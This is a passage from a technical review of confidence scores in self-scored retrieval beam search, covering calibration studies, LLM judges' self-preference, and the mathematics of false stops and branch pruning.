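Phalod tested whether P(True) outperforms likelihood by enough to justify its extra call to the model, running five open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

For each option, the software calculated the model's log-probability for the text, both as a sum over the tokens and as an average per token. The option with the highest average was taken as the model's answer, so the models didn't write answers themselves. The model was then asked in a second prompt whether that answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs with the default prompt.

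| Benchmark | Model | Average likelihood | P(True) | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
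| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) was the best score for three of the five models, and it worked very well for Qwen-7B. On TruthfulQA, it did worse than summed likelihood for every model. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the model tended to give its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.637.

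Phalod suggests that a model may detect an error in its reasoning but not a misconception it has learned. The misconception will lead the model to choose a wrong answer and then to score that answer highly. This explanation fits the results, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and Phalod presents it only as an interpretation.

The comparison with summed likelihood is flawed because the two scores rate different answers. P(True) rates the option with the highest average likelihood, while summed likelihood rates its own top option. Phalod also sorted the answers by score and averaged the error rate as more of them were accepted. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, this average was nearly the same for P(True) (0.143) and summed likelihood (0.154), even though their AUROCs were very different. This is probably because summed likelihood chose better answers.

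Average likelihood and P(True) rate the same answers, so their AUROCs can be compared fairly. Qwen-7B's AUROC was 0.33 higher with P(True) than with average likelihood on ARC-Challenge, and 0.07 higher on TruthfulQA. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's AUROC was lower with P(True) on both, although that model is about the same size as Qwen-7B and was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model.

Phalod's other results apply to stopping rules. With Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a threshold on P(True) could accept 46% of the answers while keeping their error rate at or below 10%. On TruthfulQA, it could accept only 1%, even with an allowed error rate of 20%. A stopping rule that works on one kind of question can be almost useless on another, even with the same model and prompt.

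P(True) wasn't reliably calibrated either. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B had an ECE of 0.24 despite its high AUROC, while Phi-2 had a lower AUROC but an ECE of only 0.06. Prompt wording also mattered for some models. Describing the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620 but left Qwen-7B's almost unchanged.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

Phalod scored only one answer per question, so every AUROC in that table compares answers to different questions. The other AUROCs so far also pool many questions, so none of them measures how well a score would prune a beam.

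A score that mostly reflects how hard a question is, like scorer A's in the invented example, can work for stopping but fail at pruning. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found signs of this in 20 models from several companies. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, without having it answer first. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When two models gave different replies, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better. However, the models were predicting whether they could answer a question, not scoring a particular answer.

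Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, used the same responses to measure how well scores discriminate between questions and between responses to the same question. They took five open reasoning models and sampled many solutions to competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They calculated four scores from the token probabilities, averaged over each response. For every model, all four scores discriminated better between questions than between responses to the same question.

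Some of the scores were practically useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones on the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance. For both Qwen models and Gemma 4-26B, two of the four were near or below chance, including one based on the probability of the most likely token. The scores worked comparatively well for the smaller Gemma 4-E4B, so neither model size nor the choice of score alone explains the results.

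Within-question discrimination was best for four of the five models when Zhou and colleagues averaged only over the tokens of the final answer. This favours PruneRAG's approach, which scores only the answer. However, they found that digits and symbols generally have higher probabilities than words, and that the later pieces of a word have higher probabilities than the first. A long name split into many pieces could therefore get a higher average than a short one, regardless of which is correct.

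#### Self-[In]Correct

In an earlier experiment, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*) had models answer each question several times and choose the best of their own answers, then compared that choice with a random pick from the same answers. They describe the random pick as a measure of how well the model generates answers and the model's pick as a measure of how well it discriminates between them. The ALLIES experiments do not include this comparison.

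The models' own judgement added very little. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA, where the models answered from memory:

| Model | Random pick (%) | Model's own pick (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| LLaMA-3 70B Instruct | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 58.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9 | 80.1 |

The other tests covered school mathematics, TruthfulQA and instruction following. Across all four benchmarks and 14 models, the model's own pick was significantly better than a random one in only two cases, LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA. Giving three LLaMA-2 chat models more worked examples, or examples with written reasoning, made little difference. Jiang and colleagues also tried scoring each answer separately and taking the one with the highest score, as ALLIES does, and got similar results.

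A small gain doesn't always mean poor judgement, because the choice matters only when some answers are right and others wrong. Suppose a model's answers are all correct for 76% of questions, all wrong for 16%, and evenly mixed for the other 8%. A random pick would be right 80% of the time and a perfect one only 84%. GPT-4-turbo's gain of 0.2 points would still be small compared with the possible 4, but it would be much weaker evidence of poor judgement than it appears in the table. This can't explain the result for LLaMA-2 7B, which did far worse than chance.

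The task is hard partly because the wrong answers are plausible. In a further test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong answers to TriviaQA questions with correct answers to other questions, and the models' picks then beat random ones by a large margin. Models can evidently reject answers that don't fit the question, but most wrong answers in a search do fit. A typical example is "1903" in the driver's-licence search, a plausible year associated with a relevant law.

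Stronger models tended to gain more from choosing among their own answers. LLaMA-3 70B and the two GPT models did slightly better than random choice on nearly every benchmark, so later models might do better still. But Zhou and colleagues found that several models from 2025 and 2026 were poor at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question. That study measured token probabilities, and a model that reasons about the candidates before choosing might do better.

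Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the larger the gap between two scores for the same question, the more often the higher-scored answer was correct. Even weak scores are therefore more useful when they are far apart. A search could use this by dropping a branch only when its score is well below the others. ALLIES instead keeps a fixed number of branches, so it can drop a branch for scoring 0.1 lower just as it would for scoring 0.8 lower.

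## How retrieved text and the model's own history affect the score

When ALLIES scores an answer, the prompt contains evidence that the same model helped choose. The model wrote the sub-query, picked out the facts it considered relevant, and answered from them. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *SoK*, a survey of systems that decide when to retrieve. Retrieved text and the model's own conclusions go into one working memory, and later steps read both, so they can treat a mistaken conclusion as fact. ALLIES adds to this risk by keeping only the extract, which the scoring step can't compare with the original passage.

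Researchers have tested parts of this process separately. Some used working search agents. Others supplied the passages or answers directly, so applying their results to a self-scored beam search is an extrapolation.

### Relevant, irrelevant and contradictory passages

A good score should depend on a passage's content. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested this with two older models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on factual questions. The prompt contained no document, a deliberately irrelevant one, a relevant one, or whatever a standard retriever found. They sampled ten answers per question and calculated uncertainty in several ways. The two measures that appear below are the average negative log-probability of the answers and, roughly, the number of different meanings among them. Lower values mean more confidence.

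| Measure on PopQA | Model | No document | Irrelevant | Found by word matching | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | Llama-2 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Negative log-probability | Mistral | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Different meanings | Llama-2 | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| Different meanings | Mistral | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.08 |

Any document lowered the uncertainty, even an irrelevant one. Mistral's ten answers agreed with each other as much when the document was irrelevant as when it was relevant. In some cases the answers may have agreed that the document didn't help, which would be less worrying than agreeing on a wrong name.

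When the irrelevant document left Llama-2's answer unchanged, the model became slightly less confident in it, with the negative log-probability rising from 0.90 to 0.91. The fall in the overall average must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. On those questions, the model seems to have replaced uncertain answers with new ones that it gave more confidently.

Soudani and colleagues also examined wrong answers that Llama-2 kept after receiving a document. When the document was the relevant one, uncertainty fell on all seven measures, although it should have risen because the text contradicted the answer. None of these falls was statistically significant. With documents from the word-matching retriever, five of the seven falls were significant, but some of those documents may have supported the wrong answer.

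In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with verbalized scores, the kind ALLIES uses. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two added passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were either irrelevant, on topic but insufficient to answer the question, or supportive of a wrong answer. The table compares each mixture with the correct passage alone, averaged over Natural Questions and Bamboogle.

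| Added passages | Average confidence | Fall in AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Rose | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| On topic but insufficient | Rose | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Supporting a wrong answer | About the same | 9.1% | 16.1% |

The exact size of these falls is unclear because Liu and colleagues use percentages elsewhere for both relative changes and percentage points, but the direction is the same in every row. The models became more confident when given text that added nothing useful, and they didn't become noticeably less confident when given text that contradicted the correct passage. They tended to pick one of the conflicting answers and score it as if there had been no conflict.

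The general rise in confidence mainly affects when a beam search stops rather than how it ranks branches, because all the branches in an ALLIES round have equally long histories. The threshold would become easier to pass with each round, whether or not the new evidence helped. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a survey that reports "increasingly inflated and unreliable verbalized confidence" as an agent's context grows.

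The lower AUROC suggests that pruning could be less reliable too, but Liu and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, so their figures don't show how well the scores would rank branches of one search.

P(True) did worse than verbalized scores when passages were unhelpful. Liu and colleagues compared the two on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from four benchmarks. P(True) had average AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for plain verbalized scores. With passages from a real retriever, verbalized scores were still better for three of the four models. P(True) had a strong result for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, but the model was given no passages in that test, so the result may not carry over to searches.

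### Confidence after a real search

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how tools change a model's confidence in wrong answers. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a tool, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool it had been trained to use by reinforcement learning. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups, so the ideal confidence score is 0.

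| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a faulty program often returns an error message, but a search nearly always returns something. The model may treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer. They didn't test this explanation.

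Prompting the model to search raised its confidence by only 0.02 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on HotpotQA, and the rest of the increase came with training. Some increase in confidence was justified on average, since accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% with the trained version. But wrong answers scored near 0.95, which left almost no room for correct ones to score higher.

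Results for larger models are harder to interpret. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports tests from August 2026 on 783 factual questions, with and without built-in web search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its expected calibration error also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8%, and its error from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale attributes the larger errors to overconfidence, but overconfidence can't fully explain them if the figures cover the same questions, because a model that is right 90.7% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an error of only 0.093.

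Search can improve calibration. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests agents that forecast events, cites a 2025 study in which search improved calibration on general questions. In its own tests, search helped with forecasts about sports and the economy but was often neutral or harmful for politics, science and technology.

### Scores given before and after the answer

In ALLIES, the model scores an answer after producing it. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with scoring earlier, by having search agents give their confidence after the last retrieval and again after answering. Across eight question sets, calibration error rose from 0.557 before answering to 0.633 after for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.388 to 0.515 for the instruction-tuned version.

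The earlier score wasn't clearly better at ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, its average AUROC was 0.570, compared with 0.581 for the later score. When a model is very overconfident, any lower score improves calibration, so asking earlier may have helped calibration simply by lowering the scores.

Xu and colleagues also found that the second score depended more on the first score than on the answer. In searches that ended in a wrong answer, they replaced the model's internal activations at one position with the average from searches that ended correctly. This raised the expected digit of the second score, on a scale of 1 to 9, by up to 0.36 when done at the first score, but by at most 0.07 when done at the last token of the answer. ALLIES avoids this influence by leaving earlier scores out of its scoring prompt. In a system that adds them to the history, an inflated early score could raise later scores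 throughout the search.

Evidence from programming agents also suggests that reviewing finished work doesn't necessarily produce a better score. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Predictions made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewing agents had more information. The differences weren't always significant. Prompting the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

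*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. This is an interpretation, but it fits Kumaran's finding that verbalized scores are better at predicting whether a model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right.

### Evidence the model finds but doesn't use

A model can also fail to use the right page after a search retrieves it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this with facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Luna searched for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership" on the company's site, opened none of the 18 results,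 and called the claim accurate, citing an outdated article.

The query contained the claim that Luna was supposed to check, so it probably favoured pages that mentioned Chriss as CEO. A self-scored search can be biased in the same way if a sub-query builds on a wrong provisional answer. The evidence then supports that answer because the model searched for supporting evidence.

Walters and colleagues also ran Luna and six open-weight set-ups on the same fixed set of search results. Across all of them, 6.4% of answers based only on the short snippets in the results were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers for which the model opened a page and cited it. Reading more may have prevented some of these errors, but the models chose when to open a page, so the questions in the two groups may also have differed.

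Another of their experiments more closely resembles a reasoning history that contains a mistake. The prompt began with a list of facts, one of which named a footballer's old club, and then gave the player's current Wikipedia page. When Qwen3-8B still named the old club, the new club had ranked higher partway through the model's upper layers, but the old club overtook it in later layers. The page had affected the model's internal processing without changing its answer. In ALLIES, a mistaken extract from the first round could similarly compete with correct evidence from the second.

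These experiments measured answers and verdicts on claims, not confidence scores. But checking a supplied claim is very similar to scoring one, and a model that wrongly calls a claim accurate would probably also give it a high score.

### Whether models favour their own answers

In a self-scored search, the model judges text that it wrote itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognizing their own summaries of news articles also preferred them more strongly. This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a model that writes better summaries should prefer its own more often.

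*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) used tasks with known answers to test whether models prefer their own answers out of bias or because those answers are better. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told which model wrote which. The models that solved more problems were also better judges, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. On mathematics problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

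Qwen2.5-72B's judgement was much worse when it had made a mistake. If its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU. The 97% and the 86% are compatible because its own solution was rarely the wrong one. The 86% is a better measure of a scorer's ability to catch errors, and on mathematics and MMLU this rate tended to be higher for stronger models. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced the problem.

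The 86% could still arise either because the model favours its own text or because it finds the same mistake convincing no matter which model made it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested which by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours its own text, its preference for the wrong answer should fall after the swap.

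In most cases it fell very little or not at all. On a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 30.0%, which was 6.5 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies of self-preference, including Panickssery's, and estimate that the judges' difficulty with the questions explains 89.6% of the measured effect on average.

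A real preference remained in some of the tests. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, it was absent in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters but reached 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Other language models supplied the labels for that test, so they are less certain than a mathematics benchmark's answer key.

In a beam search, a model's preference for its own text matters less than its failure to detect its own errors. The same model writes every branch, so a uniform preference would affect when the search stops but not which branches it prunes. An undetected error raises the score of a particular wrong answer and can push a correct one out of the beam.

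### One mistake in several branches

As Phalod suggested, a false belief can produce a wrong answer and then raise that answer's score. The belief can also affect several branches at once, as in this invented example. A model is asked when a bridge opened. Builders finished the bridge in 1931, but a legal dispute kept it closed until 1934. The model's false belief is that a bridge opens as soon as it is finished.

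| Branch | Evidence | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The builders finished the bridge in 1931 | 1931 | 0.9 |
| B | The designer's last project was the bridge, completed in 1931 | 1931 | 0.9 |
| C | Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1934 | 1934 | 0.7 |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

With a beam width of 2 and a threshold of 0.8, the program drops the only correct branch, stops and returns 1931. The evidence on branches A and B is accurate, but both treat "finished" as "opened", and the scoring call repeats this mistake. A majority vote would also return 1931, since the two wrong branches agree.

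Suppose the model makes this mistake on 20% of such questions. If branches A and B made it independently, both would be wrong on only 4% of the questions. If a single false belief causes the mistake in both branches, both are wrong on 20%, and adding more branches does little to correct the error.

The mistaken extract in the driver's-licence search is a real example of one error affecting both an answer and its score.

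The evidence that branches of one search share errors is indirect, because none of the experiments described here counted how often branches repeat an error. Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that judges often favor a wrong answer because of the question, regardless of who wrote the answer, but their judges weren't part of a search.

Using a different model as the scorer removes only the errors that the two models don't share. In Walters and colleagues' study, the models in the controlled test were more likely to fail on prompts where Luna failed in its own live search. This held for seven of nine types of failure, with odds 1.8 to 6.5 times higher. The models read the same search results in that test, so misleading pages may explain some of the overlap.

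### When evidence makes checking easier

However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. ALLIES needed a well-chosen sub-query to find when Britain first required driving licences. Once the evidence gave the date as 1 January 1904, the scorer only had to confirm that the date referred to the right requirement. A model might do this reliably even if it couldn't have answered from memory.

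Walters and colleagues' results suggest that good evidence helps a model reject outdated claims if the model reads it. They had models check 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the relevant page in a list of search results, and none when the same page was already in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B went from accepting 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

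The page in that test was always current and contained the answer. A scorer that reads just as carefully will approve a wrong answer if the extract supports it. Good evidence makes it easier to check whether an answer matches the text, but the scorer also has to judge whether the text is correct and complete.

The best support for self-scores in a working search comes from *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp questions that require finding obscure information on the web. Both models were badly overconfident, and at most 53% of the answers they scored between 90 and 94 were correct. But the scores were still useful for deciding which answers to reject, because almost none of the answers scored below 70 were correct, while accuracy for those scored above 95 was more than twice the average.

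Some of this could come from pooling easy and hard questions, but the scores also helped choose among answers to the same question. Ou and colleagues compared a plain vote over ten attempts with a vote that weighted each answer by its score. On BrowseComp, weighting raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 47.5% to 52.2% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 36.7% to 38.7%. On the Chinese version, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 50.5% to 53.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at 59.9%.

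Ou and colleagues also used the scores to decide when to stop. If an answer scored below a threshold chosen using separate questions, the model tried again, up to ten times. The table compares three versions of this method, which differ in what the model received from earlier attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Nothing | A summary of the previous attempt | Rejected answers, with an instruction to give a different one |
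|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp | 52.1% | 48.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Chinese version | 51.6% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | 41.3% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese version | 59.2% | 53.4% | 54.3% |

Starting from scratch beat using a summary in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.8 points. In three of them, the model with the summary also stopped after fewer attempts. This is consistent with the model's own history raising its confidence more than its accuracy, but the summaries may have hurt in other ways, such as by steering the model back to the same pages. ALLIES passes the whole history to every later step, and its experiments don't test a version that starts again without it.

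## Why selecting the highest score favours scoring errors

A model's scores can be right on average and still mislead a search, because the search keeps only the answers with the highest scores, and those scores are the most likely to be too high. The effect grows as the model scores more answers.

### The chance of a false stop

If each wrong answer independently has a 10% chance of scoring above the stopping threshold, the chance that at least one passes in a round with n wrong answers is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 34% for four wrong answers, 47% for six and 81% for 16. ALLIES scores four answers in its first round on Natural Questions and six on WebQ.

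The 10% figure is invented but not extreme. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 6.44% on HotpotQA for a model trained to judge whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient. At that rate, four independent judgements would include at least one false positive 23% of the time, and 16 would do so 66% of the time.

If some of the answers are right, the search may still return one of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, τ the chance that a right answer passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. An answer is both right and passing with probability a = τp, and it passes at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the program picks at random among the passing answers, the chance that it returns a right one is

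P(right) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where N is the number of answers. The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of passing answers that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so it sets a ceiling on accuracy.

The table applies the formula to two invented questions, with τ at 80% and f at 10%.

| Share of answers that are right | Answers scored | Nothing passes | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer |
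|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 23% | 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 16 | 0.3% | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | 4 | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| 5% | 16 | 10% | 27% | 63% |

On the harder question, scoring 16 answers instead of four doubles the chance of both a right answer and a wrong one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) analysed repeated attempts with an imperfect checker. When a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models.

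ALLIES returns the highest-scoring answer instead of a random passing one. Iyengar shows that as the search widens, the accuracy of this rule approaches the fraction of top-scoring answers that are correct. So if a model gives scores in multiples of 0.1, a very wide search on a question is only as accurate as the answers to it that score 1.0.

A pass that comes after many failures also deserves less trust. In Iyengar's model, the first pass on a given question is equally likely to be false whenever it comes, but a long run of failures suggests that the question is hard, like the second one in the table. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when human experts re-checked solutions that had passed a verifier, the share of false passes was larger for problems that had needed more attempts to get a pass. In a search that gathers evidence, however, later answers may also be better informed,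 which is a reason to trust them more.

### How much the winning score overstates

Suppose a model scores four answers that all deserve 0.70, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 0.80, which is the ALLIES threshold. The chance that at least one score reaches the threshold is 50%. With 16 such answers, the highest score averages 0.88 and the chance rises to 94%.

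Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler in 2006. For beam search, *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* approximates the inflation of the best of m wrong answers as

σ√(2 log m),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring error. This simplified formula is accurate only for large m. For three wrong answers it gives 1.48σ, while the true figure is 0.85σ.

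The same work suggests subtracting the estimated inflation from the winning score, but doesn't include a test of this. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a round wouldn't affect pruning, but it could reduce false stops, because it has the same effect as raising the threshold when there are more answers. In the example above, the correction would be 0.10 for four answers and 0.18 for 16.

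An inflated winning score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives a maximum useful number of candidates,

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

where Δ is the true advantage of the one right candidate over the wrong ones. With Δ equal to σ, n̂ is 2.6, and with Δ equal to 2σ it is 8.4. Beyond n̂, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the right one, and the paper predicts that search will do worse than taking a single sample.

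That prediction doesn't follow from the paper's own assumptions. If every candidate's score is equally noisy and the right candidate has a higher true value, it is more likely to score highest than any particular wrong one. Choosing by score then beats choosing at random, however many candidates there are. If right answers also make up a constant share of the candidates, Iyengar's formula for the highest score implies that accuracy keeps rising as the search widens.

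Some searches do get worse as they widen, so their errors must have some other structure. One possibility is that wrong answers' scores vary more than right answers' scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that a wrong answer can then score highest even if wrong answers have a lower average. Suppose right answers average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong ones average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With one of each, the right answer scores higher 74% of the time. With eight of each, the highest-scoring right answer averages 0.77 and the highest-scoring wrong one 0.81, so a wrong answer usually scores highest overall.

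### Losing the right branch

Pruning can discard the right branch at every level of a search. If that branch survives each round with probability 0.9, it survives two rounds with probability 0.81 and four with probability 0.66.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive this risk from the scorer's errors. They study beam search over the steps of mathematical solutions, with scores from a *process reward model*, a separate model trained to score intermediate steps. They write the score of a branch as

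score = V + β + ε.

V is the branch's true value, such as its chance of reaching the right answer. The bias β is a systematic error that stays the same if the model scores the branch again. The noise ε is a random error, drawn independently for each branch from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Rating the current answer, as ALLIES does, introduces this kind of bias. β is large and negative for a branch that could lead to the correct answer but doesn't yet contain enough information to give it, like the one that has just found Stanton Moore in the album example.

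#### The bound for one round

Joo and Klabjan call a branch viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. The others are dead ends. Suppose a round has N₊ viable branches and N₋ dead ends, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring branch. The chance that it keeps a dead end is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^N₊ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N₋].

- Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.
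- Γ is the largest advantage that any viable branch has over any dead end before noise, counting both value and bias.
- λ sets the height of an imaginary bar, measured from the best viable branch's score before noise. The bound holds for any λ, so one uses the value that makes it largest.

The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable branch scores below the bar, and the factor in brackets is a lower bound on the chance that at least one dead end clears it. If both happen, a dead end gets the highest score. This can also happen in other ways, so the true risk is higher than the bound.

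In a round with one viable branch and three dead ends, where Γ equals σ, the lower bound is largest when λ is about −0.3σ. The first factor is then Φ(−0.3) = 0.38, and the second is 1 − Φ(0.7)³ = 0.56. Their product is 0.22, so the program keeps a dead end at least 22% of the time.

With a beam width of w, the search loses every viable branch only if at least w dead ends outscore all of them. The bracketed term then becomes the probability that at least w of the N₋ dead ends do so, when each does so independently with probability 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ).

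The table compares the bound with the exact risk and with the risk when branches are kept at random. Throughout, Γ equals σ, all viable branches are equally good, and all dead ends are equally bad.

| Viable branches | Dead ends | Branches kept | Bound on losing every viable branch | Exact risk | Risk if kept at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 22% | 45% | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 8% | 20% | 50% |
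| 1 | 15 | 1 | 49% | 74% | 94% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 14% | 33% | 75% |

Keeping a second branch more than halves the risk. Adding 12 dead ends to the first case raises the risk from 45% to 74%. If three of the 12 new branches are viable, the risk instead falls to 33%. A wider search therefore helps only if the model proposes more viable branches.

Bias can be worse than noise. If bias reverses the gap in the first row, so that dead ends score σ higher on average, the exact risk rises from 45% to 93%, which is worse than choosing at random.

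#### Accumulation over depth

Joo and Klabjan extend the bound to a whole search. If δₜ is the minimum risk of losing the right path at level t, given that the search is still on it, then

P(still on a right path at the end) ≤ E[(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)],

where T is the number of levels and E is the average over possible searches. If every level resembled the first row of the table, this would limit survival to 61% after two levels and 38% after four. The exact figures would be 30% and 9%.

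The risk at each level includes the chance that the model proposes no viable continuation. If each of N continuations is viable with probability p, the chance of having none is (1 − p)ᴺ, or 32% for four continuations at p = 0.25. Generating more continuations reduces that chance but usually adds dead ends too.

Joo and Klabjan assume that the scorer's bias and noise never grow with depth, because later steps are closer to the answer. In their model, the risk accumulates even if the scorer improves with depth. Retrieval may violate this assumption, since unhelpful passages can make a model's scores less accurate.

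### Keeping branches that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, changes which branches survive without changing the scorer. It assumes that the scorer makes similar errors on similar branches. If the program keeps several near-copies, one error can inflate all their scores. The program therefore looks for the set of branches with the highest value of

sum of scores − B√(sum of similarities).

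The second sum covers every ordered pair of branches in the set, including each branch paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the scorer's internal representations. B sets how large the shared errors might be. The program estimates B from how much the step scores vary within a solution. If the assumption about similar errors holds, the penalty is the largest total error the set's scores could contain.

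In the invented bridge example, branches A and B both answered 1931 and scored 0.9, while branch C correctly answered 1934 and scored 0.7. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between A and B and 0.3 between A and C, and the error size is 0.7. Keeping A and B gives 1.8 − 0.7√3.8 = 0.44. Keeping A and C gives 1.6 − 0.7√2.6 = 0.47, which is higher, so the search keeps the correct branch.

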